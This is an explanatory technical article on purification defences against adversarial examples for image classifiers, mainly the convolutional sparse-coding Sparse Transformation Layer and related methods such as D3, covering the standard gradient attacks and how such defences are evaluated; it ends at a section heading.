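# Attack-agnostic adversarial defences that project images onto a sparse-coding manifold, and how they are evaluated

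## Adversarial examples, purification and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In most of the research, the classifier is a neural network that labels photographs, with labels such as "cat" or "truck", and the change is often too small for a person to notice. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that they could compute imperceptible perturbations that changed a good network's prediction more or less at will. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy summarised that work in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and noted that the same adversarial image often fools classifiers with a different architecture or different training data, so an attack can work without access to the target network.

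Purification defences transform every incoming image to remove a possible perturbation before classification, whereas some other defences change the classifier itself. A purifier is attack-agnostic when its designers build and train it without examples of any particular attack. Sun, Tsai and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding*, proposed such a purifier, the Sparse Transformation Layer (STL), which rebuilds each image from a few learned patterns. They claim that it stays robust across image resolutions, perturbation sizes and datasets. The strength of that claim depends on how perturbations are measured and what the attacker is allowed to know.

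### Measuring a perturbation

Treat an image x as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Let f be the classifier and y the correct label. Another image x′ is an adversarial example if

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where d is some distance and ε, the budget, is small. This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong label will do. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. That is harder for the attacker, so, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out, the more demanding thing for a defender to argue is robustness to untargeted attacks.

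The choice of d determines what kinds of change the budget allows. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 distance is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, use all three on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. Their budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ (eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file), 0.6 in ℓ2 and 30 in ℓ1. The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change every number, but only slightly, while the ℓ1 budget would let an attacker change 30 of the image's 3,072 numbers from minimum to maximum brightness.

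Sun and colleagues instead report relative ℓ2 size, the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image:

‖x′ − x‖₂ / ‖x‖₂.

They use values of 0.04 and 0.08. The measure comes from *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), which averages it over the test images. Converting it to an ℓ2 length requires an assumption about the image's brightness. If the root-mean-square value of the numbers in a 32×32 colour image is 0.5, the image has an ℓ2 length of 0.5 × √3072, or about 27.7, and a relative size of 0.08 is a length of about 2.2. Spread evenly over the image, that changes each number by 0.04, or about 10/255. The table applies the same assumption to other budgets.

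| Budget | ℓ2 length | Relative ℓ2 size | Root-mean-square change per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative ℓ2 size 0.04 | 1.1 | 0.04 | 5/255 |
| Relative ℓ2 size 0.06 | 1.7 | 0.06 | 8/255 |
| Relative ℓ2 size 0.08 | 2.2 | 0.08 | 10/255 |
| ℓ2 length 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 3/255 |
| ℓ∞ distance 8/255 | at most 1.7 | at most 0.06 | at most 8/255 |

The assumption is only roughly right. Guo and colleagues equate an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 with a relative size of 0.075 for one of their example images. If the attack changed every pixel value by the full 0.03, that image has a root-mean-square value of 0.4, and a relative size of 0.08 is then nearer 8/255 than 10/255. An absolute ℓ2 budget also can't be carried over from small images to large ones, because the same relative size corresponds to an ℓ2 length seven times as great at 224×224 pixels as at 32×32, although the change per pixel value is the same.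 Nor does "ℓ2" always mean length. Athalye and colleagues normalize by the number of pixels, and their ℓ2 budget of 0.005 on large photographs is, on the natural reading, a relative size of about 0.01, an eighth of Sun and colleagues' larger setting.

### The standard attacks

Nearly all the attacks use the classifier's gradient. The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and computes how a small change in each pixel value would change that loss.

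The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once. It moves every number by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)).

The basic iterative method (BIM, or iterative FGSM) repeats the step several times. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does too, but it starts from a random point within the budget and moves the image back to the nearest point in the permitted region whenever a step leaves it.

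Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works. Szegedy and colleagues' original method minimized the squared ℓ2 distance plus a loss term that rewards the wrong label, and searched for the best balance between the two. DeepFool pretends that the boundary between two labels is flat near the image, steps onto it, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), comes in versions for several distances. The ℓ2 version, as Guo and colleagues write it, minimizes

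‖x − x′‖₂² + λ · max(−κ, Z(x′)_c − max over k ≠ c of Z(x′)_k),

where Z holds the network's raw scores for each label, c is the label it gave the clean image, λ sets the balance between the terms and κ is a safety margin. The penalty stops falling once some other label leads by that margin.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a given network when added to almost any image, so the attacker computes it once and reuses it.

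Evaluations of purifiers often scale minimal perturbations up to a fixed size. Guo and colleagues multiply the CW perturbation by a constant to reach a chosen relative size. *Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Shrivastava and Tuzel, 2018) likewise scales all its perturbations to a relative size of 0.06. Scaling makes a perturbation larger than the attack needed, but keeps the direction chosen for the original target and does not re-optimize it against the defence.

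### Training on attacks, or cleaning the input

The main alternative to purification is adversarial training: make adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. In the version that Madry and colleagues introduced, training solves a min-max problem,

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and δ for the perturbation. PGD supplies the inner maximum. The trainer must therefore choose an attack and a distance in advance, and this is where attack-agnostic designers see their opening.

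There is good evidence that the choice leaves a mark. Bakiskan and colleagues trained a network on ℓ∞ perturbations and found 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, but only 20% under their ℓ1 attack. Guo and colleagues took a network that others had trained on FGSM examples and tested it on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. At a relative size of 0.06 it labelled 69% of FGSM images correctly, 5% of BIM images and 2% of DeepFool images. A network behind a simple cropping defence scored between 41% and 50% on every attack they tried. Sun and colleagues ran a milder comparison against FGSM training, with universal perturbations as the surprise:

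| Attack, relative ℓ2 size 0.08 | Dataset | FGSM-trained network | STL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| Universal perturbation | CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 86.4% |
| FGSM | Ten ImageNet classes, 64×64 | 79.8% | 75.1% |
| Universal perturbation | Ten ImageNet classes, 64×64 | 67.2% | 77.2% |

These comparisons make purification look somewhat better than it is. FGSM is a weak attack to train on, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, warn that a network will not resist strong attacks if the attack used to train it often fails to find adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues attacked Madry and colleagues' PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. It kept 47% accuracy, and they did not dispute the original claims. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, the attacker could see the whole of the adversarially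 trained network but did not know about the cropping, which they acknowledge favours their side.

Purification still has advantages. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that a defence should not depend on any one attack, since new ones keep appearing. A purifier needs only clean images to learn from and can in principle be placed in front of any classifier, including one that somebody else trained, although Sun and colleagues get their best figures by retraining the classifier on purified images. Adversarial training was also hard to carry out at the scale of ImageNet when these purifiers appeared.

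### What the attacker knows

In the clearest definitions, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a black-box attacker knows neither the classifier's weights nor the defence, a grey-box attacker knows only the weights, and a white-box attacker knows both. For defences that make random choices, Athalye and colleagues add that a white-box attacker knows the distribution of those choices but not the particular draw. A black-box attacker can still train a substitute network and hope that its adversarial examples transfer to the target classifier, or search by trial and error if they can submit images and see the labels.

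Papers do not use these labels consistently. Guo and colleagues define white-box as knowledge of the architecture, the weights and the defence strategy. But in the experiment they call white-box, they attack an ordinary ResNet-50 (a widely used 50-layer image classifier) and apply the transformation only afterwards, so the attack takes no account of the defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their own "grey-box" setting is the same as Guo and colleagues' "white-box" setting. Guo and colleagues also call their comparison with adversarial training white-box in one place and grey-box in another. It is safer to ignore the label and check which functions the attacker computed gradients through.

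Attacks can also be static or adaptive. A static attack is an off-the-shelf method that is not tailored to the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed for the specific defence being tested. A white-box attack is not necessarily adaptive, since an attacker who knows everything about a defence can still run a standard method that happens to fail on it. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences whose authors tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also complain that authors often reuse an adaptive attack from an earlier defence without considering how it should change.

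The defended system computes f(g(x)), where g is the purifier. If g picks patches from a database or solves an optimization problem, its gradient may not exist or may be useless to an attacker, which makes it harder to adapt an attack to the purifier. This is called gradient obfuscation, because the defence hides useful gradients from attackers without removing the adversarial examples.

Athalye and colleagues answered with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image forward through the real purifier and the real classifier, exactly as the defender would. On the way back, when computing the gradient, the attacker replaces g with a smooth function that behaves similarly. The simplest stand-in is the function that returns its input unchanged, which is reasonable because a purifier is supposed to return nearly the image it received. The attacker then just evaluates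 the classifier's gradient at the purified image:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

Each such step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more of them, but the errors tend not to matter over many iterations. The forward pass should still use the real defence, because Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes made the attack far weaker, and useless against one defence.

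If a defence crops or resizes each image at random, the gradient computed for one crop or size may be misleading for the next. An attacker using Expectation over Transformation (EOT) therefore samples the random choice several times, computes the gradient for each sample and follows the average. The attacker can combine EOT with BPDA against a purifier that is both random and non-differentiable.

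### From autoencoders to image quilting

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues credit the first defence against adversarial perturbations to Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Gu and Rigazio purified images from MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. One of the autoencoders was attack-agnostic because they trained it to remove random Gaussian noise from digits, without using any adversarial examples. With the milder of two noise levels, the error on attacked digits fell from about 100% to between 5% and 12%, depending on the classifier.

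They then attacked their own defence, something many later authors did not do. Since an autoencoder followed by a classifier is just a longer network, they computed new adversarial examples against the pair. The defended system was easier to fool than the undefended one. With autoencoders trained on adversarial examples, the average distortion needed was 0.038 to 0.051, against 0.084 to 0.098 for the classifiers alone (their distortion measure averages over pixels, and is not the relative size above). They report the same weakness for the autoencoder trained only on Gaussian noise, but give no figures. One explanation they offer is that an autoencoder is trained without regard to the classification task and so has blind spots of its own. The paper, which began the work on purification, concluded that one should train the whole network for smoothness instead, and proposed a design that raised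 the necessary distortion to between 0.102 and 0.107.

Others continued to try transforming the input, including with simple methods such as JPEG compression. In a 2018 conference paper, Guo and colleagues argued that the existing transformations were too simple to remove enough of the perturbation. They tested five and found two particularly effective. Total variation minimization keeps a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the smoothest image consistent with them. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs, choosing a close match for each part of the input from a database of a million patches. With a ResNet-50 retrained on quilted images, quilting defeated 80–90% of attacks at relative perturbation sizes approaching 0.08, when the attacks had been made against an ordinary network. When the attacker had the weights of the retrained networks but not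 the transformations, the better defences classified at most about half of the adversarial images correctly.

Gu and Rigazio argued that an attacker can always send gradients back through a preprocessing step. Guo and colleagues responded by choosing steps that are random and hard to differentiate, and they counted both properties as strengths of the defence. They left attacks designed specifically for their transformations to future work.

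## How a convolutional sparse-coding layer cleans an image

Image quilting rebuilds a picture from patches of real photographs. The STL instead rebuilds it as a sum of small learned patterns, which it chooses by solving an optimization problem that penalizes their use. The penalty is meant to exclude patterns that would reproduce the perturbation while keeping those that represent the photograph. Whether this works depends on the perturbation's direction as well as its size, and an example with four numbers shows why.

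### Sparse coding

Let x be a signal, written as a list of p numbers, and let D be a dictionary, a table whose columns d₁, …, dₘ are the atoms. Each atom is also a list of p numbers. A code α holds one coefficient per atom and rebuilds the signal as the weighted sum

Dα = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + αₘdₘ.

The code is sparse if most of its coefficients are zero, and its support is the set of atoms with non-zero coefficients. Computing a signal from its code takes only multiplication and addition. Finding a code for a given signal usually means solving an optimization problem, as Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg point out in *Convolutional Dictionary Learning* (2017).

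The obvious approach is to allow k atoms and look for the combination with the smallest error. For a general dictionary this is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method avoids searching through an enormous number of combinations in the worst case. Most researchers therefore charge for the size of the coefficients instead of counting them:

minimize over α: ½‖x − Dα‖₂² + λ‖α‖₁.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. The problem is convex, so a descent algorithm reaches the global minimum. The absolute-value penalty also makes some coefficients exactly zero. It grows by λ per unit of coefficient, however small the coefficient is, so if an atom reduces the error at a slower rate than that, its coefficient becomes zero. A squared penalty grows more and more slowly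 closer to zero, so it would leave many small coefficients.

Signal-processing researchers long relied on ready-made atoms such as wavelets, which are localized ripples at different scales. In 1996 Olshausen and Field instead learned the atoms from patches of natural images. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) describes the many later uses of this idea in image processing, including denoising. With a suitable dictionary of atoms, a photograph has a few large coefficients, while random noise spreads thinly over all the coefficients, so removing the small ones removes mostly noise. An adversarial perturbation is not random noise, however, and need not spread thinly.

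### A worked example with four atoms

The coding problem has an exact solution when the atoms are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. The signal then has an exact code β = Dᵀx, distances between codes equal distances between signals, and the problem falls apart into a separate one for each coefficient:

minimize over αᵢ: ½(βᵢ − αᵢ)² + λ|αᵢ|.

If αᵢ is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives αᵢ = βᵢ − λ, which is possible only when βᵢ is larger than λ. Negative coefficients work the same way in mirror image, and for anything between −λ and λ the minimum is at zero. Altogether,

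αᵢ = sign(βᵢ) · max(|βᵢ| − λ, 0).

This operation, soft-thresholding, moves every coefficient towards zero by λ, or to exactly zero if its magnitude is less than λ. Mairal and colleagues contrast it with hard-thresholding, which sets small coefficients to zero and leaves large ones unchanged.

This example uses λ = 0.2, the default in the STL, and a clean signal with coefficients (3.0, 1.2, 0.1, −0.05). The table shows how coding changes the signal without perturbation and with three different perturbations.

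| Perturbation | Its length | Coefficients before coding | Coefficients after coding | Distance from the clean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (3.0, 1.2, 0.1, −0.05) | (2.8, 1.0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.14 | (3.0, 1.2, 0.2, −0.15) | (2.8, 1.0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) | 0.14 | (3.1, 1.1, 0.1, −0.05) | (2.9, 0.9, 0, 0) | 0.14 |
| (0, 0, 0.25, 0) | 0.25 | (3.0, 1.2, 0.35, −0.05) | (2.8, 1.0, 0.15, 0) | 0.15 |

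Coding removes the perturbation (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1) completely, but only just, because the third coefficient is exactly at the threshold. The perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) has the same length but passes in full, because it falls on atoms that the clean signal already uses. Coding subtracts 0.2 from both the clean and the perturbed coefficient, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. The perturbation (0, 0, 0.25, 0) pushes the coefficient of an unused atom over the threshold. Coding reduces this perturbation to 0.15, but the output now contains a pattern absent from the clean output.

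The clean signal has an ℓ2 norm of about 3.23, so the perturbations have relative ℓ2 sizes of roughly 0.04 and 0.08. These sizes are realistic, since Sun and colleagues use the same two settings for FGSM.

Coding also changes the clean signal by a distance of 0.30, which is larger than any of the three perturbations. A classifier after the layer therefore receives an input further from the original photograph than the attacked image was.

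If the layer codes its own output, it shrinks the coefficients again, from (2.8, 1.0, 0, 0) to (2.6, 0.8, 0, 0), and after fifteen passes they are all zero. The layer is therefore not a projection in the strict sense, which would leave any point already in its target set unchanged, although Sun and colleagues say that it "projects" images. In this example, hard-thresholding with a cut-off of 0.2 would meet that requirement, but it would still let the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) through.

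### From patches to whole images

A 224×224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, and it is impractical to learn a dictionary of unstructured atoms that long. The usual solution is to cut the image into small overlapping patches and code each one independently. Choudhury, Swanson and colleagues (2017) object in *Consensus Convolutional Sparse Coding* that patch dictionaries are highly redundant because they have to store shifted copies of the same pattern.

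Convolutional sparse coding (CSC) stores each pattern once, as a small filter that can be used anywhere in the image. Every filter has a feature map, a grid the size of the image whose entries give the pattern's strength at each position. Convolving the filter with its map places a scaled copy of the filter wherever the map is non-zero, and adding the results for all filters rebuilds the image. In *Fast and Flexible Convolutional Sparse Coding*, Heide, Heidrich and Wetzstein (2015) list as an advantage that the method works on the whole image and so captures how neighbouring regions depend on each other. The filters don't depend on the size of the image, which is one reason to expect the same design to work at different resolutions.

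Sun and colleagues write the problem as

minimize over {f_{i,c}}, {z_i}: ½ Σ_{c=1}^{C} ‖x_c − T(x)_c‖₂² + λ Σ_{i=1}^{K} ‖z_i‖₁

subject to

T(x)_c = Σ_{i=1}^{K} f_{i,c} ⊗ z_i, and ‖f_{i,c}‖₂² = 1 for every i and c.

Here x is the input image and x_c is one of its C colour channels, usually three. T(x) is the rebuilt image, K is the number of filters, f_{i,c} is the part of filter i that belongs to channel c, z_i is the feature map of filter i, and ⊗ is convolution. The first sum is the reconstruction error over all channels. The second is the sum of the absolute values in the feature maps, and λ sets its weight relative to the error.

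The constraint on the length of the filters prevents rescaling from reducing the penalty. Without it, doubling a filter and halving its feature map would give the same image with half the penalty, and repeating this would shrink the penalty towards zero.

The feature maps have no index c because the colour channels share them. If a filter appears at some position, it appears there in red, green and blue with the same coefficient. Choudhury and colleagues introduced this sharing for images with a dimension too short to convolve over, such as colour. On photographs with 31 wavelength channels, they found that sharing worked far better than coding each channel separately.

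With the filters fixed, CSC is ordinary sparse coding with a very large dictionary, whose atoms are copies of every filter at every position. For a 32×32 colour image and 64 filters, the dictionary has 65,536 atoms to describe 3,072 pixel values, so it cannot be orthonormal. Neighbouring copies of a filter overlap, so changing one coefficient changes the best values of the others, and the solution no longer has a simple formula.

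λ still acts as a threshold. Multiplying an atom and the leftover x − T(x) entry by entry and adding the results gives their inner product, which measures how well they match. At the minimum, the absolute value of this inner product is exactly λ for each atom in use and at most λ for each unused atom. An unused atom enters the code when a perturbation would otherwise push the absolute value of its inner product above λ.

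### Learning the filters and coding an image

Sun and colleagues learn the filters from clean images only, alternating between finding feature maps for the current filters and finding filters for the current feature maps. They call the problem biconvex, meaning convex in either set of unknowns while the other stays fixed. Strictly, that holds for the filters only if the constraint allows lengths up to 1, as Choudhury and colleagues have it, rather than requiring them to be exactly 1. Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg report that the choice makes no significant difference in practice. Because the problem is not convex in both sets together, the alternation can settle on filters that are good but not the best possible.

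For each half of the problem, Sun and colleagues use the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers (ADMM), which splits a difficult problem into easier ones and gradually forces their answers to agree. In the version for coding that Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg describe, the algorithm keeps two copies of the feature maps, X and Y, together with a running total U of the differences between them. With s for the image and ρ for a setting that mainly affects the speed, it repeats three steps:

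1. Choose the X that minimizes ½‖DX − s‖₂² + (ρ/2)‖X − Y + U‖₂². This makes the reconstruction accurate and ignores sparsity.
2. Set Y to the result of soft-thresholding X + U by λ/ρ. This makes the maps sparse and ignores the image.
3. Add X − Y to U, so that a lasting disagreement pulls harder on the next round.

Choosing X takes the most computation. It requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each coefficient, which is 65,536 unknowns for a small CIFAR-10 image. But a Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication at each frequency, which splits the system into 1,024 independent systems with 64 unknowns each.

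Updating the filters works similarly, except that the algorithm pads each filter with zeros to the size of the image before the transform. It then crops the result to the filter's window and rescales it to length 1. Memory was a serious obstacle because the feature maps of all the training images have to be available together. In a test on 100×100-pixel images, the best earlier method ran out of memory at 1,000 images. Choudhury and colleagues divided the images into blocks, updated a separate copy of the filters for each block, and averaged the copies until they agreed. This let them learn a dictionary from 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and Sun and colleagues follow their method.

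For each new image, clean or attacked, the layer solves the coding problem and passes the rebuilt image T(x) to the classifier. By default, a dictionary has 64 filters of size 8, and λ is 0.2.

Sun and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the filters change at this stage. In their account of the method, the filters come from clean images and stay fixed while the layer finds feature maps for the new image. But they label this stage "Joint Optimization" in their pipeline diagram, and in the caption they describe choosing a dictionary and then "jointly" optimizing its filters and the feature maps. They also describe the output as the solution to a non-convex problem when they explain why attackers will struggle to compute gradients. That fits joint optimization, since the coding problem is convex when the filters are fixed, as they note.

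The filters are probably fixed across images. Standard CSC uses one dictionary for all samples, and *Online Convolutional Sparse Coding with Sample-Dependent Dictionary* proposes dictionaries that vary by sample as a departure from that standard. Sun and colleagues also give the attacker full knowledge of the dictionary in their white-box tests, which makes most sense if the dictionary doesn't change from one image to the next.

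Keeping the filters fixed matters for security because, if the layer could adjust them to each input, an attacked image would influence the filters meant to clean it. Sixty-four colour filters of 8×8 pixels contain 12,288 numbers, four times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Fixed filters also matter for attacks, because the layer then solves a well-behaved convex problem, and its derivative is much easier to understand than the term "non-convex" suggests.

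### Keeping the dictionary small

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose defence also rebuilds images from a few atoms, use between 10,000 and 40,000 patches. Sun and colleagues use 64 filters. They keep the number low because the filters in a small dictionary have to capture the most common patterns, and because extra filters tend to learn fine, rapidly varying detail. With enough of these extra filters, the layer can rebuild almost any patch, including the perturbation.

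This has some independent support. The ImageNet dictionary of Choudhury and colleagues, with 100 filters of 11×11 pixels, contains filters that look like noise, which were not a concern for their goal of restoring damaged images. Sun and colleagues also varied the number of filters. With more filters, accuracy rose on clean images and fell on attacked ones, while filter size made little difference.

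The drawback is that natural images vary too much for one small dictionary to rebuild them all well. So Sun and colleagues sort the images into groups and learn a dictionary for each, which is what "stratified" refers to in the title of their paper. The sorting has several stages:

1. They shrink the images to 32×32 pixels and train an autoencoder to remove added Gaussian noise from them. Its compressed version of each image serves as a short list of features.
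2. They group the training images by these features with k-means, an algorithm that finds a chosen number of centres and assigns each point to the nearest. CIFAR-10 and the ten-class version of ImageNet get 4 clusters, and the full ImageNet gets 10.
3. They learn a separate set of filters from the clean images in each cluster.
4. For a new image, they compute its features, look up the most similar training images and let these vote on the cluster. The layer then codes the image with that cluster's dictionary.

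No stage uses adversarial examples, so the design is fully attack-agnostic. Sun and colleagues say they avoided building their image space with a neural network because such a network is itself vulnerable to attack, yet the autoencoder, which is a neural network, decides which dictionary the layer uses. They justify this by observing that an image and its attacked version usually end up close together in the autoencoder's features. That observation concerns attacks on the classifier, but an attacker could also target the autoencoder, as Gu and Rigazio did with their own.

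Assigning an image to the wrong cluster might do little harm, because the clusters seem to contribute little. With retrained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and the ten-class ImageNet, using clusters instead of one universal dictionary changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in most tests, and by 2.4 points at most. Most of the cleaning seems to come from the sparse coding.

Sun and colleagues call the set of images that the layer can produce the quasi-natural image space, and describe it as several low-dimensional linear subspaces stitched together, one for each cluster. This description is misleading about the dimension, because the layer has 64 feature maps for three colour channels, which gives more than 21 coefficients for every number in the image. Unless all the filters miss the same frequency, they can be combined to reproduce any image exactly, natural or not.

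The penalty does not rule out any image either. In the four-atom example, the layer outputs any given code if the input signal's non-zero coefficients are each 0.2 further from zero than the code's. Some images incur a larger penalty than others, and the layer reconstructs them only if they are present strongly enough in the input. With smooth filters, fine-grained patterns incur a larger penalty because rebuilding them takes large coefficients that mostly cancel out. Sun and colleagues offer this as one explanation of why their defence works, since existing gradient-based attacks often add high-frequency perturbations. The explanation is plausible for the attacks they had seen, but it does not cover an attacker who deliberately uses smooth perturbations.

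### Retraining the classifier and setting λ

The last part of the design deals with the damage that coding does to clean images. Sun and colleagues pass all the clean training images through the layer and train the classifier on the results, so that it learns from the same kind of slightly blurred images it will receive in use. On clean CIFAR-10 images, an undefended network scores 93%. Putting the layer in front of it lowers the score to 84%, and retraining raises it to 90%.

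λ controls how much the layer removes. Sun and colleagues raised it step by step on the ten-class ImageNet without retraining the classifier. Accuracy on clean images fell, and the gap between clean and attacked accuracy narrowed. The four-atom example shows the same trade-off. In the table, the second column gives the distance between the clean signal and its reconstruction. The other columns give how much of each perturbation remains after coding, measured as the distance from the clean output.

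| λ | Change to the clean signal | Remainder of (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1) | Remainder of (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) | Remainder of (0, 0, 0.25, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

Raising λ removes perturbations on unused atoms, but perturbations on the atoms in use remain until λ is large enough to start deleting those atoms from the clean image too.

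### The two conditions on the transformation

Sun and colleagues state what they require of the transformation T. For a clean image x with label y, an adversarial version x′ within distance ε of it, and the classifier f,

1. f(T(x′)) = f(T(x)) = y, and
2. d(T(x′), T(x)) ≪ ε.

The goal of the defence is to satisfy the condition on labels. Satisfying the condition on distances helps because, if the layer brings x and x′ much closer together, the classifier can learn a smoother function and still label both correctly.

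Bringing the images closer together is easy, but it isn't enough. A transformation that turned every picture into the same grey square would satisfy the distance condition perfectly and leave nothing to classify. Adversarial examples also show that two images can be close and still get different labels. The same label is guaranteed only if the remaining distance is smaller than the distance from T(x) to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer, and the condition does not include this requirement.

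The optimization problem balances reconstruction error against sparsity for one image at a time and does not include x′, so any closeness between T(x) and T(x′) is a by-product. The worked example shows that this by-product is unreliable. For (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1), the outputs are identical, so the condition on distances holds. For (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0), the outputs are exactly as far apart as the inputs, so the condition fails. For (0, 0, 0.25, 0), the distance falls from 0.25 to 0.15, which is hardly "much less".

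How much of a perturbation passes through the layer depends on how the perturbation was chosen. Suppose that an image uses 5% of the atoms in an orthonormal dictionary, and that a perturbation points in a random direction and is too weak to bring in new atoms. About 5% of its squared length then falls on the atoms in use, so about 22% of its length survives. An attack computed against the bare classifier is not random, but it is not aimed at those atoms either, so the layer should remove a good part of it. An attacker who knows the dictionary can put the whole perturbation on the atoms in use, and it then passes in full. This also holds for overlapping filters, as long as the perturbation doesn't change which atoms are in use or the signs of their coefficients.

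The real filters leave similar room for an attacker to bring in new atoms. With pixel values between 0 and 1, suppose the attacker changes every value by 8/255. If the signs of the changes are random, their inner product with an 8×8 colour filter is typically about 0.05, well under the threshold of 0.2, so the changes can have almost no effect on the code. If the attacker matches the signs to the filter, the inner product can reach 0.75, which is enough to add patterns of the attacker's choice.

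So the condition on distances can hold for attacks that ignore the layer but fail for attacks that account for it. Sun and colleagues designed the STL mainly for black-box and grey-box attackers and acknowledge that it is highly susceptible to white-box ones.

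## Other projections placed before a classifier

The STL lets a perturbation through in full when it falls on atoms that the image already uses. Some other purifiers also use dictionaries, but separate the image from the perturbation by limiting the number of atoms per patch or discarding the sizes of the coefficients. Others replace the dictionary with a neural network trained to model photographs.

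### D3: patches rebuilt from a few atoms

The closest relative of the STL is D3, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. It cuts the image into overlapping square patches, rebuilds each patch separately and averages the results where patches overlap. It picks the atoms by matching pursuit, a greedy method:

1. Compute the inner product of the patch with every atom in a dictionary, and pick the atom with the largest absolute value.
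2. Add that atom, multiplied by its inner product, to the output. Subtract the same amount from the patch, which leaves a residual.
3. Repeat with the residual, until the output contains κ atoms.

In the main ImageNet experiments, κ is 4 or 5. The atoms D3 selects keep their full coefficients, without the shrinkage that the STL applies, and the others contribute nothing.

D3 uses a separate dictionary for each round of matching pursuit, whereas the ordinary algorithm uses the same one throughout. The first dictionary contains patches of clean photographs, and each later one contains what is left of such patches after the earlier rounds. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this design by measuring how many patches come out the same (within a tolerance) from a clean image and its attacked version, and how close a rebuilt clean image is to the original. With κ = 2, separate dictionaries gave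 a matching rate of 0.88 and a reconstruction quality of 0.83, compared with 0.80 and 0.81 for a single dictionary.

D3 fills its dictionaries with patches sampled from training images, favouring regions where a classifier's output is most sensitive to the pixels. This saliency weighting raised classification accuracy by 4% over sampling from anywhere in the image. It also makes the dictionary depend on a particular classifier, although not on any attack. D3 adds a sampled patch only if the existing atoms reconstruct it with a relative error above 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of about 58 degrees. If the atoms are far apart, a small perturbation is less likely to change which one matches best.

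D3 discards a lot of the image. A reconstruction quality of 0.83 means that rebuilding a clean image changes it by 17% of its norm, nearly three times the relative size of the attacks in the same paper (0.06). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore fine-tune the classifier on rebuilt images. Using more atoms per patch preserves more of both the image and the perturbation, while larger patches preserve less of both.

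The projection was designed to let its output vary in only a few directions around any given image, so that an attacker would have few ways to change it. The paper's formula allows one direction for every 64 pixels with four atoms per 16×16 patch, but it assumes that patches do not overlap. In the experiments, the patches overlap by 75%, so each pixel is in sixteen patches and the upper limit rises to one direction for every four pixels.

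D3 also has a randomized version, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added to defend against attackers who know the dictionaries. For each patch, this version searches a random fifth of the atoms and picks one of the two best matches at random. This lowers accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point.

Mitro, Bridge and Prestwich (2018), in *Denoising Dictionary Learning Against Adversarial Perturbations*, tried a simpler patch method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They rebuilt overlapping 8×8 patches by orthogonal matching pursuit, which recalculates all the coefficients whenever it adds an atom. They did not retrain the classifiers. They used 38 atoms for MNIST and 2 for CIFAR-10. These are presumably counts per patch rather than dictionary sizes, since a dictionary of two atoms could hardly rebuild a photograph.

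Mitro and colleagues describe learning the dictionary from clean versions of the same test images that they then attacked and repaired. This is a serious flaw, because a real defender would not have those clean versions. Mitro and colleagues say that patches from clean training images could be used instead, but they do not report a separate test of this. They also give no accuracy for clean images after reconstruction, so it is unknown how much reconstruction lowers accuracy on them.

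### Keeping the signs and discarding the sizes

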